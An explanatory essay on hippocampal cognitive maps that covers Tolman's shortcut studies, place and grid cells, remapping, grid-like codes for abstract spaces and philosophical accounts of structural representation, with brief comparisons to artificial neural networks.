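# Hippocampal cognitive maps as structural representations, and their counterparts in artificial neural networks

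## What is a cognitive map, and how could it represent anything?

A cognitive map is an internal organisation of relations between places, or between other items, that supports inferences beyond direct experience. For example, an animal with a cognitive map could reach its destination by a path it has never walked. The term comes from a 1948 article by the American psychologist Edward Tolman, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". Thirty years later, the anatomist John O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel located the map in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe. Philosophers have since adopted the hippocampal map as their standard example of a brain state that represents something by sharing its structure. Researchers have also trained artificial neural networks in which some units behave rather like cells in the hippocampus.

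The reader of a paper map decides what its marks stand for. Nobody reads the map in a rat's head, so something else must make it a map at all, and a map of one place rather than another.

### Tolman's shortcut

Many psychologists of the 1940s thought that a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses, each triggered by a stimulus. Tolman thought that the rat also learns where the food is. The two accounts predict different behaviour once the familiar route is closed, and Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested this in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round table-top, run through a walled alley and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again to reach food. A 5-watt lamp six inches behind the food box was the only light in the room.

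After each rat had made five full runs, the experimenters changed the maze. They blocked the alley, removed the old route beyond it and attached a fan of new paths around the table. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 ran to the end of path 6. The experimenters counted choices on only twelve paths, leaving out six shorter ones, so an even spread would have put four or five rats on each. Only 9 per cent took the two paths closest to the old route, where one would expect habit alone to send them.

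Tolman used this result as one of his arguments in the 1948 article. He compared the rival theory to a telephone switchboard, which connects each incoming call to an outgoing line, and his own to a map control room, where the animal works its impressions into a tentative map before it acts. Commentators disagree about how literally he meant this. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the maps were metaphors, or diagrams of the causes of behaviour, and points out that Tolman hardly mentioned them again in the remaining twelve years of his career. Most commentators take him more literally. Tolman wrote that something like a field map forms in the rat's brain, which Delmore has to explain by appealing to the "field" diagrams Tolman had been drawing since the 1930s. O'Keefe and Nadel thought Tolman's maps were "good metaphors" but presented their own as something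 that exists in the brain.

They also objected that, with a lamp at the goal, a rat could find the food without a map by running towards the light. Tolman and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that the lamp shone straight at the rats in training but at an angle of 50 degrees on path 6, and that only five rats in total chose the neighbouring paths 5 and 7, where the light looked much the same. Later work supports them on this narrow point, since rats in similar mazes almost never headed for the light.

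Most later experiments have not reproduced Tolman's shortcut result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 13 published studies with 47 experiments, including the original, and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. The most common result, found in 32 per cent, was a preference for the paths right beside the old route. Differences in the breed of rat, the training, the scoring or the lighting do not explain why Tolman's animals did so much better, and Duvelle and Grieves judge his study a poor demonstration of map use when taken on its own. The study still clearly illustrates the kind of behaviour that would require a map, but it is weak evidence that rats have one. The argument for a map in the hippocampus started from other findings.

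### The map moves into the brain

In a summary of their 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) hypothesize that the hippocampus is a mapping system. They wanted this single hypothesis to explain several observations. Some hippocampal neurons in freely moving rats fire according to where the animal is, and a rhythm in the electrical activity of the hippocampus accompanies movement. Rats with hippocampal damage, in their view, stop exploring and stop learning places, and people with such damage suffer profound amnesia.

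Tolman had left the idea vague, so they defined a map as a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions between the places. Two or three stimuli in a distinctive arrangement are enough to identify a place. Any spot usually offers many such arrangements, so the animal does not depend on any particular landmark. The animal gets the distances and directions from its own movements as it explores.

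O'Keefe and Nadel contrasted the map with two kinds of route knowledge. A guidance tells the animal to approach a cue or keep a certain distance from it ("go to the light"), and an orientation specifies a movement ("turn right 90°" at the corner). A rat that ran to Tolman's lamp, as in the complaint about his experiment, would be following a guidance. They held that route knowledge builds up in small steps and is prone to interference between similar items from different contexts, whereas a map takes in a new item all at once and keeps two identical items apart if they are in different places. Above all, an animal with a map can head for or avoid a place it cannot currently perceive, using any available route.

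O'Keefe and Nadel also held that the brain uses several frames of reference centred on the body, and that the hippocampal map uses one that stays fixed while the animal moves. The difference can be seen with two balls on a billiard table. If a red ball is to the left of a blue one, an observer who walks round to the far side will see it on the right, although neither ball has moved in relation to the room. Following Kant, O'Keefe and Nadel thought that the fixed framework is built into the mind and that experience fills it in.

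They also made a bolder conjecture about humans, that one hemisphere builds spatial maps and the other builds semantic maps, which underlie the understanding of connected speech. The details were speculative, but the idea that one kind of machinery could organise both relations between places and relations between ideas is important for artificial networks, because many of them never deal with space.

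### Content, vehicle and correspondence

To call the hippocampus a map is to call it a representation, an internal state or arrangement that stands for something else and can be accurate or inaccurate. A representation's content is what it is about and what it conveys about that thing. A road map that puts the bridge upstream of the church has inaccurate content if the bridge is downstream. The vehicle is the physical or computational state, or relation between states, that carries the content. A road map's vehicle is ink on paper. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents, so a flat sheet can show a steep valley.

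The clause about relations matters most for the hippocampus. On a road map, the gap between two dots carries information that neither dot carries by itself. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) uses as its illustration the hypothesis that the corresponding vehicle in the rat is the tendency of particular place cells to fire together. Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular part of an environment. On this hypothesis, the pattern of joint firing resembles the pattern of distances between locations.

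"Resembles" needs a definition, and Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives one that follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Take a set of internal items with a relation R among them, and a set of external items with a relation S. There is a structural correspondence between the two if some mapping f takes the internal items onto the external ones, leaving none out, in such a way that for every pair of internal items a and b:

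R holds between a and b if and only if S holds between f(a) and f(b).

Suppose a corridor has four places in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and a rat has four cells, A, B, C and D. Let R be "fires together strongly with" and S be "is next to". The pairs A and B, B and C, and C and D fire together strongly, while the other pairs rarely fire together. Let f send A to 1, B to 2, C to 3 and D to 4. Let g be the reverse, sending A to 4, B to 3, C to 2 and D to 1.

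| Pair of cells | Strong joint firing? | Places under f | Adjacent? | Places under g | Adjacent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes | 1, 2 | yes | 4, 3 | yes |
| B, C | yes | 2, 3 | yes | 3, 2 | yes |
| C, D | yes | 3, 4 | yes | 2, 1 | yes |
| A, C | no | 1, 3 | no | 4, 2 | no |
| B, D | no | 2, 4 | no | 3, 1 | no |
| A, D | no | 1, 4 | no | 4, 1 | no |

Mappings f and g both pass on every row. Of the 24 ways to pair the four cells one to one with the four places, only these two preserve adjacency. If we swap the places for B and C in f, for instance, A and B still fire together strongly but now stand for places 1 and 3, which do not touch. The correspondence therefore rules out most mappings, but it does not settle which end of the corridor is which, and that matters to a rat that needs to know which end has the food.

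A further fact could break the tie, for example that cell A fires when the rat stands at place 1. A richer relation could also break it. If the gap between places 3 and 4 is longer than the others, and joint firing weakens with distance, only f fits. But the richer pattern would fit any other row of four things with the same spacing just as well, including four lamp-posts in a street the rat has never seen.

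It is also difficult to explain how such a map could be wrong. Suppose that cells A and D also began to fire together strongly. The four cells would then form a ring, and no mapping onto the row would pass the test. If some independent fact ties A to place 1 and D to place 4, the map now wrongly puts the two ends of the corridor side by side. Without such a fact, the cells don't correspond to the places and so can't misrepresent them.

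Structural correspondences, then, are too common to make something a representation on their own. Philosophers usually add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning roughly that the correspondence helps to explain the system's success at some task. A structural representation is a representation whose content depends at least partly on a structural correspondence that the system exploits. The qualifier "at least partly" allows for whatever else decides between f and g.

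Maps are usually contrasted with detectors, such as thermostats. A detector is a mechanism that is typically triggered by a specific condition and then causes a particular effect. Artiga discusses a simplified example of a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on at the ultrasound of a hunting bat and helps the cricket escape. A single place cell looks rather like a detector, since it fires when the rat arrives in one spot. The claim that the hippocampus holds a map is about the relations among many such cells.

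Even the cricket's cell has a structural correspondence to its surroundings. If the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise, then mapping "on" to ultrasound and "off" to background noise makes the first relation correspond to the second. Some critics conclude that detectors are structural representations. Artiga answers that this follows only on a loose reading of "use", because the cricket relies on each state of the cell separately and not on the relation between them, whereas someone who uses a map to travel from Paris to Berlin relies on the distance between the dots. By that standard, the four cells in the corridor might be no more than four detectors. If nothing later in the brain responds to their joint firing, the rat doesn't use the pattern, even though an experimenter can see it.

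### The artificial counterpart

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, each of which holds a number called its activation. A typical unit multiplies the activations it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Units are usually arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. The list of activations in a layer at a given moment is an activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In the kind of training that matters most here, the network predicts something, such as the next item in a series. A procedure then measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the network predicts well, using internal codes that nobody wrote by hand. A transformer, the type of neural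 network behind most of today's language models, processes sequences of tokens. These may be pieces of words or, in some models of the hippocampus, observations made along a route. A mechanism called self-attention lets each position in the sequence draw on information from other positions.

The same definition of structural correspondence applies to artificial neural networks. The internal items can be units or activation vectors, and the relation can be how similar two vectors are. If a network's units map onto place cells in a way that preserves the relations among the cells, and the cells map onto places in a way that preserves the relations among the places, then the units also map onto the places. A network that closely matched the hippocampal code would therefore automatically have a correspondence to space, as well as the mirror image of that correspondence, and it might use neither.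 This raises the question of what follows about content when a brain and an artificial network share a map-like code.

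## What do place cells and grid cells do?

O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971. They recorded single neurons in the hippocampus of rats that could move freely around a small platform, and noted what each animal was doing when a neuron fired. Eight of the 76 neurons fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform, facing a particular way. Eight cells are little evidence for a theory of the hippocampus as a map, and their responses were not purely spatial. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021) recall in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* that the first of these cells fired only if something touched the rat while it was in the right spot.

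Later recordings strengthened the evidence for this idea. The area where a place cell fires, its place field, stays the same over repeated visits. In open arenas it stays much the same whichever way the rat faces, and it usually persists when the lighting changes or some landmarks are removed.

Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the hippocampal formation that lies next to the hippocampus and supplies much of its input. Torkel Hafting and colleagues described them in 2005 in rats foraging in a circular enclosure two metres across. A place cell usually has only one or two fields in a small enclosure, but each grid cell had many, arranged in a lattice of equilateral triangles, with neighbouring fields 39 to 73 cm apart. The lattice persisted in the dark. Nothing in the enclosure had a triangular layout, so the pattern had to come from the rat's brain.

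A grid has a spacing (the distance between neighbouring fields), an orientation, and a phase (the grid's position relative to the room). Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module share a spacing and an orientation but differ in phase, so together they cover the whole floor.

### From many cells to one position

A single place cell's firing gives little information about where the rat is. In the corridor from the previous section, cells A, B, C and D fire most at places 1, 2, 3 and 4. If B fires at half its top rate, the rat could be on either side of place 2. If A is also firing and C is not, the rat is probably on the side nearer place 1.

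Researchers turn this reasoning into a calculation. Suppose that in a quarter of a second each cell i fires nᵢ spikes. For every place x, they work out

score(x) = P(n₁ given x) × P(n₂ given x) × P(n₃ given x) × …

where each factor is the probability that the cell would fire that many spikes if the rat were at x. The place with the highest score is the best estimate, assuming that all places were equally likely beforehand and that the cells vary independently. If B's two spikes have a probability of 0.2 at both place 1 and place 3, they do not help to choose between them. If A's single spike has a probability of 0.3 at place 1 and 0.05 at place 3, the scores become 0.06 and 0.01, and place 1 wins. Silent cells count too, since silence is unlikely in the middle of a cell's field.

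Working out a rat's position from grid cells takes a further step, because a module's activity repeats across the floor. Combining modules with different spacings can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a rat on a straight track has one module with a spacing of 30 cm and another with a spacing of 40 cm. The first module indicates that the rat is 10 cm past a multiple of 30, so it could be at 10, 40, 70 or 100 cm. The second indicates that it is 30 cm past a multiple of 40, so it could be at 30, 70 or 110 cm. Only 70 cm is on both lists, and the combination does not recur until 190 cm, which is 120 cm further on. A third module with a spacing of 50 cm would extend the distance before a repeat to six metres. The usable range would be shorter in practice, because real neurons are noisy and positions that almost match can be mistaken for matches.

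In rats, grid spacing increases from tens of centimetres at the top of the medial entorhinal cortex to about three metres at the bottom. The fields of several modules coincide in only a few places, and these coincidences may drive place cells. The brain might also compare the modules to work out how far away a goal is. Nobody has yet established that it uses the range of spacings for either purpose.

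### The torus

*Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses a common mathematical description of a grid cell, the sum of three plane waves. The waves are like three sets of parallel ripples crossing a pond at 60 degrees to one another, and the cell fires where the crests of all three meet. Every cell in a module has the same ripples, only shifted, so the module's pattern repeats from one tile of floor to the next. The tile can be drawn as a rhombus. A rat that walks off one edge produces the same activity as a rat that walks in at the opposite edge. Joining the left and right edges of the rhombus makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

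Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape in the activity of real cells. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats, using probes with many recording sites, and found six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. They treated the firing rates of a module's cells at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, then reduced this space to six dimensions. To find the shape of the resulting cloud of points, they put a ball around every point, grew the balls until they all overlapped, and measured how long each hole lasted. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one hollow interior. All six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

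On an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, the firing fields lost their strict regularity, but the joint activity still lay on a torus and most cells kept roughly the same position on it. In five of the six modules, a cell's firing was easier to predict from the position on the torus than from the rat's position in the room. The torus was also present in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The one module that lacked it in both kinds of sleep had only 72 cells, which may be too few for the method to work.

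A sleeping rat in a box gets no sensory information about moving through space, so its senses cannot be imposing the pattern moment by moment. Gardner and colleagues take the result as support for continuous attractor networks, in which connections among the cells permit only a limited, continuous range of joint patterns, and inputs push the activity from one permitted pattern to the next. Oscillations in the brain's activity also seem to matter. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) analysed real data and a simple model and found that oscillations play a key role in producing the torus.

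The states of a single grid-cell module form a torus, which is a different shape from a floor. This matters for representation because each state corresponds to a whole lattice of places, so states and places match one to one only within a single tile of the lattice. Matching a whole room one to one requires several modules together, or the place cells.

### Steps and landmarks

Path integration means updating an estimate of position by adding up one's own movements:

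new position = old position + velocity × time elapsed.

A grid module updates its estimate of position by shifting its activity across the torus to match the animal's movement. Head direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way, can supply the direction. This works in the dark, but small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts until an external cue corrects it. Contact with a wall, for example, reduces the drift in grid cells.

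Experimenters can make the two sources of information conflict. In 1996, O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded place cells in a box with movable walls. When they stretched the box, fields moved or stretched too, and different cells followed different walls. The fields shifted only about half as far as the walls, which suggests that the cells combine information from the walls with the rat's own measure of distance. In 2007, Caswell Barry and colleagues found that the firing patterns of grid cells also stretched about half as much as the box.

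Landmarks also fix the map's orientation. If an experimenter moves a single white card a quarter of the way round the wall of a circular enclosure, the place fields rotate with it. When the walls are featureless, the fields follow the rat's internal sense of direction, and an experimenter can rotate them by disturbing that sense. These facts could determine whether the map represents the corridor or its mirror image.

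In mice, the internal pattern of grid cell activity can stay intact while its link to the outside world shifts. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports that grid cell activity formed a torus in mice that ran on a wheel along a virtual track with their heads held still. Changing the visual contrast, or how far the scene moved for each step, altered the torus's alignment with the track but not the torus itself.

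### A different map for each room

When an animal enters a different environment, its place cells change where they fire. Some fall silent, others start firing, and those that fire in both environments change their positions relative to one another. This is called remapping, and Robert Muller and John Kubie described it in 1987. Later experiments found milder forms. In partial remapping, only some of the cells change. In rate remapping, the cells fire in the same places but at different rates.

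Non-spatial changes can also trigger remapping. Michael Anderson and Kate Jeffery changed the colour or smell of a box without changing its shape. Some cells responded to the colour, others to the smell, and some to the colour only when one of the smells was present. Place cells can also remap when the animal switches tasks in the same room, and occasionally when nothing has changed. One place can therefore have several maps. In a later experiment, rats kept running to an unmarked goal after a colour change had altered part of the map, though they also stayed close to the walls as if the box were new to them.

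Remapping shows that neighbouring place cells need not represent neighbouring places. Two cells with adjoining fields in one room may fire at opposite ends of the next. If place cells carry a map, they do so through a pattern of joint firing, which has to be found anew for each environment. Grid cells in the same module, by contrast, largely keep their relative phases from room to room, and grid cells that are close together in the tissue tend to have similar phases, according to rodent studies cited in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* (Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues, 2024). Any model of the system has to explain why place cells reorganise so much more than grid cells. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, a neural network model of the hippocampal formation, offers one explanation.

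### Sounds, birds and people

The hippocampal map may be one use of a more general mechanism if the same cells also organise things other than places. In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) trained rats to control a sound with a joystick. While a rat pressed the joystick, a tone rose from 2 kHz, and releasing it between 15 and 22 kHz earned the rat a drop of water. The tone rose at different speeds on different trials, so the rats could not succeed by timing alone. They released the joystick in the target range on about 71 per cent of trials.

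Of 2,208 neurons in the hippocampus, 40 per cent changed their firing over the course of the task, as did 51 per cent of 1,164 in the medial entorhinal cortex. More than half of the firing fields that occurred during the sound matched particular frequencies better than the press or release of the joystick. Many of the neurons also had spatial fields when the rats foraged for food. A quarter of the place cells and a third of the grid cells changed their firing during the sound task. When the experimenters played the same tones to idle rats, only 1.7 per cent of 295 hippocampal cells responded, compared with 31.1 per cent during the task. In other animals that received a reward after each sound, about 20 per cent responded.

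These results show that the cells can respond to more than place. Aronov and colleagues acknowledge that a rat could solve the task by learning to let go at one particular sound, so the results don't show that the rats used a map of pitch. The researchers also couldn't check whether the fields formed a grid, because the grid cells produced at most a few fields along the single dimension of frequency.

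O'Keefe and Krupic's more basic objection is that the rats did the task in one spot, so a cell that seemed to respond to a pitch might have been responding to that pitch in that place, much as the first place cell responded to a touch in one place. In their review of the literature, hippocampal responses to sounds, smells and objects almost always depended on location when researchers tested for it. One exception comes from an experiment that moved scented cups around a platform. Ten of 127 cells responded to smell with no other correlate, although the two most selective also showed strong effects of location. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* (2026) raises another possibility, that pitch is already partly spatial because we associate high notes with high places. Recording the same cells while rats performed the sound task in several places would test the objection directly.

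The human experiments use spaces that are harder to reduce to location. Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, taught people a two-dimensional "bird space" of cartoon birds that varied in leg length and neck length, and had them learn which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, participants watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and then chose the symbol they would have reached. A direction in this space is a ratio, such as two units of leg for each unit of neck. The functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) signal, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity, varied with direction in a six-fold pattern, with peaks every 60 degrees. This happened in much the same brain regions that show such a pattern during spatial navigation.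 The pattern was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

*Inferences on a multidimensional social hierarchy use a grid-like code* (Park, Miller and Boorman, 2021) describes an experiment with a space that participants never saw, unlike bird shapes, which vary continuously in view. Twenty-one people learned about 16 entrepreneurs who differed in competence and popularity. They compared only two entrepreneurs at a time, one rank apart, and learned the two dimensions on different days. In the scanner, they chose the better business partner for a given entrepreneur. A pair's value was their higher competence rank multiplied by their higher popularity rank. If one entrepreneur ranked 3 in competence and 1 in popularity, and the other ranked 2 and 4, the pair's value was 3 × 4 = 12. Participants chose correctly almost 99 per cent of the time without having been taught these combined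 values, though only people who had done well in training took part.

Activity patterns in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex were more alike for people who were closer together in the two-dimensional hierarchy. Park and colleagues also found a six-fold signal for the direction of the imaginary line from the entrepreneur to each candidate. They found no such signal with four, five, seven or eight peaks, and the six-fold signal appeared again about nine days later. The participants had never learned these directions, so the task resembles Tolman's shortcut more than the rats' sound task does.

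### Why a six-fold signal is weaker evidence

An electrode can show the triangular lattice of a single grid cell. An fMRI study fits a curve to the combined signal from a small block of tissue:

signal = a + b × cos(6(θ − φ)).

Here θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the supposed grid, a is the average signal, and b measures the strength of the effect. Researchers estimate φ from one part of the data and test for the effect in another. A positive b means the signal is higher when movement follows an axis of the grid.

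This effect is surprising because a block of tissue contains many grid cells with different phases. A single cell's fields lie closer together along some directions than others, but if the phases are evenly spread, the total firing should be about the same in every direction. Bin Khalid and colleagues simulated three ways a six-fold signal could arise. Some grid cells might also prefer head directions that line up with the grid. Cells might tire with repeated firing, which would matter more along a grid axis because a path there crosses the fields of fewer cells, but more often. Or the block might contain cells with similar phases. All three produced the signal under ideal conditions, but its strength varied by orders of magnitude and depended on the paths people took. Head direction gave the best explanation. The available recordings did not clearly support similar phases and were too limited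 to settle whether tiring could explain the signal.

The explanation that works best for walking relies on head direction, so it is hard to apply to the studies of birds and entrepreneurs, where moving through the abstract space doesn't involve turning the head. It would need cells that prefer a direction in that space, and an fMRI signal cannot show whether such cells exist. The entorhinal cortex is also hard to scan. Constantinescu (2016), the bird study, notes that the brain map in *Figure 2* merges two versions of the data because the processing that improved the signal in the entorhinal cortex weakened it elsewhere.

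Other groups have since reported grid-like signals for another social space (*Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, 2024) and for emotion concepts (Ma and Kragel, *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, 2026). *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* reports a different pattern for speech sounds, so not every space produces a grid-like signal. The repeated findings make it unlikely that the six-fold signal is a fluke, but its source is still uncertain. Recordings from single human grid cells are rare because they require patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

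### One map, many fragments or a graph?

The regularity of grid cells persuaded many sceptics that the hippocampal map is metric, meaning that it preserves distances and angles to scale, but researchers soon found exceptions. The grid expands temporarily when a rat enters a new environment, and it is distorted in irregularly shaped enclosures. In a hairpin maze, where rats ran up and down parallel corridors, the regular pattern persisted along the corridors but not across them. The cells' firing fields also did not form a regular grid in rats climbing through a three-dimensional lattice or in bats flying through open space.

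Walls also seem to divide the map into separate parts. In 2015, Hugo Spiers and colleagues recorded place cells in four identical compartments along a corridor. Changing one compartment's walls from white to black caused remapping only there. Removing the internal walls from the rest of the environment did not alter the map of the unchanged compartment. Francis Carpenter and colleagues found that grid cells at first repeated the same pattern in two adjoining compartments, although a rat keeping track of its steps should be able to tell them apart. With experience, the pattern slowly became more continuous across the two.

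Jeffery concludes from findings like these that the map is a mosaic of fragments, some of them overlapping, which differ in scale and in how accurately they preserve distance. In her view, the map exists to support useful behaviour and does not have to represent the world accurately. The evidence comes mostly from rodents in small, walled laboratory enclosures, and it may not apply to whales or migrating birds.

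A more radical alternative is that animals store a graph, a set of places with links between those that connect directly. The London Underground map is close to this, since it shows which stations are adjacent but not how far apart they are or the true direction from one to another. An animal with a graph could take a detour along familiar links, but it could not work out a shortcut across unexplored ground unless the links also included distances and directions. Some researchers combine the two ideas, proposing a metric map of each local area and a graph that connects the areas.

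The combined view fits the recordings better than either extreme, because a rigid metric map would not stretch with the box and a pure graph does not explain why the fields move only half as far as the walls. However, there is little evidence that place cells store the links. In a 2021 experiment by Éléonore Duvelle and colleagues, rats explored several rooms while the experimenters changed which rooms connected by opening and closing doors, and the place cells did not remap. Information about connections may instead appear in replay, when place cells fire in rapid sequences that trace routes while the animal rests or pauses. The evidence for this is that replay sequences bend around barriers.

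The errors a map can contain depend on which relations it preserves. If it preserves only whether one can go directly from one place to another, it can misrepresent which rooms connect but not how long a corridor is. A mosaic of local maps might represent distances within a room, correctly or incorrectly, but not the distance to the next building.

### Where the animal is, or where it is looking

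Both sides of the dispute over metric maps and graphs assume that the cells stand for places the animal occupies. In *Hippocampal Revolutions*, Rolls argues that this is mainly true of rodents. Many hippocampal neurons in primates respond to the location the animal is looking at, wherever it is standing. Rolls and his colleagues, who discovered these "spatial view cells", recorded from monkeys as they walked around an area 2.5 metres square in a large laboratory. One cell fired when the monkey looked at part of a particular wall, from many positions on the floor. In another cell, half a second of firing carried an average of 0.217 bits of information about where the monkey was looking and 0.001 bits about where it was.

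Some of these cells also tracked the location the monkey was looking toward as it moved its eyes in the dark with the curtains closed. The tracking failed after a few minutes, at about the time the experimenters also became disoriented. This resembles path integration applied to gaze.

Other laboratories have since found neurons in macaques, marmosets and humans that respond to viewed locations. Rolls also found a few monkey neurons that coded the animal's own position, so the difference between species may be in the proportions of these two types of neuron. Rodent place cells respond to more than the animal's position. On a narrow track, many fire only when the rat runs in one direction, and in one experiment, a bar moving past a stationary rat activated place cells.

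Spatial view cells could still form a map, since viewed locations have distances and directions between them just as occupied ones do. But the cells would correspond to places the animal looks at rather than places it occupies. A monkey's spatial view cell may correspond to a patch of wall across the room, whereas a rat's place cell corresponds to the spot where the rat is.

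## Why do philosophers treat the hippocampal map as the standard case?

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that perception tells us about the structure of the physical world but not about what has that structure. Newman argued that if this were so, we would know little more than how many things there are, because any collection of things has every structure its size allows, under some relation or other. Any attempt to explain representation by structural correspondence faces the same difficulty.

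A correspondence is easy to manufacture. If we pair four macaques, ranked 1 to 4 in their troop, with four pebbles in any way we like, we can define a relation V that holds between two pebbles whenever the first pebble's macaque outranks the second's. V is just a list of six ordered pairs, but it matches the dominance hierarchy perfectly. In the corridor example, only two of the 24 ways to pair cells with places preserved adjacency, because the example fixed the relation among the cells in advance as strong joint firing. If we could choose the relation freely, all 24 could be made to preserve adjacency.

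We could try to ban made-up relations like V and allow only natural ones, such as being heavier than something. Nicholas Shea, the philosopher whose definition of structural correspondence Artiga follows, thinks that applying the ban to both sides of the correspondence would exclude too much. It would also let in relations that the brain doesn't use, such as differences in the colour of neurons. Suppose the bodies of cells A, B, C and D ran from pale to dark pink in the same order as the places along the corridor. Being next in shade would then correspond to being next in place, just as joint firing does. But nothing in a rat's brain responds to the hue of a neuron, so dyeing all four cells grey without harming them wouldn't change how the rat runs. The hues don't help explain how the rat gets around, so they don't represent anything.

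An animal can also use a set of signals without using the relations among them. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls corresponds to height. A vervet that hears the eagle call looks up without comparing that call to the other two. The calls carry information about predators, but there is no evidence that the monkeys learn anything about height from the relation among them.

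Shea's solution, in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), is that a correspondence helps to determine content only if the system uses it, and most correspondences are not usable. He points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the mountains and rivers of India, but the British still went to great trouble to survey India. The survey gave them a map on which a relation they could easily see, the distance between two marks, matched one they cared about, the distance between two places.

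### The argument about the rat

The hippocampus became a test case partly because of an attack on the idea of representation in neuroscience. Morgan (2013) introduces the attack in *Representations gone mental* by imagining a physiologist who tells us that kidneys use representations to filter blood. We would ask what was representational about the process, and a description of how the kidneys work would not answer us. William Ramsey asked the same question about cognitive science in a 2007 book. He concluded that the "representations" in most theories of neural networks and brain circuits are detectors, which pass a signal along and don't stand for anything. He accepted internal models that share the structure of their targets, but associated them with older theories that treated the mind as a processor of symbols. A map made of place cells would be such a model in a brain circuit, where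 Ramsey thought they were rare, and he later used it as an example himself.

Shea's argument that the rat has such a model, which he expanded in a 2018 book, has four premises:

1. Place cells with nearby fields tend to activate one another, so joint firing among the cells corresponds to nearness among the places.
2. Later processing in the rat's brain responds to the joint firing itself, and not merely to each cell separately.
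3. Distances between places matter to something that the rat has learned or evolved to do, such as getting back to food.
4. The rat succeeds at this partly because joint firing matches distance.

He concludes that when two place cells fire together, or one straight after the other, this represents that their places are near each other.

The correspondence in the first premise depends on relations among the place cells, not on where the cells sit in the tissue. These relations form when the rat explores, because cells that fire one after another along a path become linked. A rat could have working place cells with no useful relations among them. It could still learn, for instance, to press a lever whenever the cell for the top right-hand corner fired.

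The second premise, causal sensitivity, is that later processing responds to the internal relation. Shea's evidence is replay, along with similar sequences that occur just before a rat sets off. He supposes that the rat runs through several sequences ending at the food and takes the route whose sequence finishes soonest. If each step from one cell to the next took 20 milliseconds, the sequence for a five-step route would take 100 milliseconds and the sequence for an eight-step route would take 160. The rat would choose the shorter route by comparing these times. It would also treat every pair of linked cells alike, as one more step, as Shea requires.

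This is the least secure premise. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that there is little evidence that the sequences cause the rat's choices. Shea (2021) replied in *Representation in Cognitive Science* by pointing to newer evidence from humans, but agreed it was not conclusive. The rat might instead rely on a "successor representation", a record of which places it tends to visit after leaving each place. Shea thinks this would still be a representation, since the brain would compute with it, but not the map he described.

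The third premise explains why the map is of the corridor and not of the street with matching lamp-posts. Shea rules out the street by asking what the rat's behaviour is for. On his account, a system has a "task function" when it produces an outcome robustly, for example by reaching the food from many starting points, and when something has stabilised that behaviour, as natural selection or learning from reward can. The rat keeps going back to the end of the corridor because it has eaten there, and the lamp-posts played no part in stabilising that behaviour.

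The fourth premise is success relevance, meaning that the rat does better when joint firing matches distance more closely. Shea adds that the match must explain the success directly. If joint firing matched differences in brightness between places even better than it matched distances, brightness would still be the wrong content, because it could help to explain how the rat reached the food only through its connection with location. As a rough test, he suggests favouring the candidate relation for which a closer match with the cells would most improve the animal's chances.

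The test won't always give a single answer. Joint firing could represent that two places are 12.4 cm apart, or only that they are quite close. Shea prefers the more precise reading if precision helps the rat, but accepts that several slightly different scales may explain its success equally well. In that case, the content is indeterminate among those scales. Some vagueness seems right, given that grid patterns and place fields stretch and break up.

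### What one cell represents, and what two represent

The argument above is about relations and depends on cell A standing for place 1, which Shea explains differently. On his account, a place cell represents a place because its firing correlates with the rat's being there and because the rat relies on that correlation to act appropriately. This is why the cells represent the corridor rather than its mirror image, even though the relations fit both equally well.

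The two kinds of content can therefore be wrong separately. If cell A fires while the rat is at place 3, the rat's brain misrepresents its location. A false link between A and D would misrepresent how the places are related, even if every cell fired only when the rat was in the right place.

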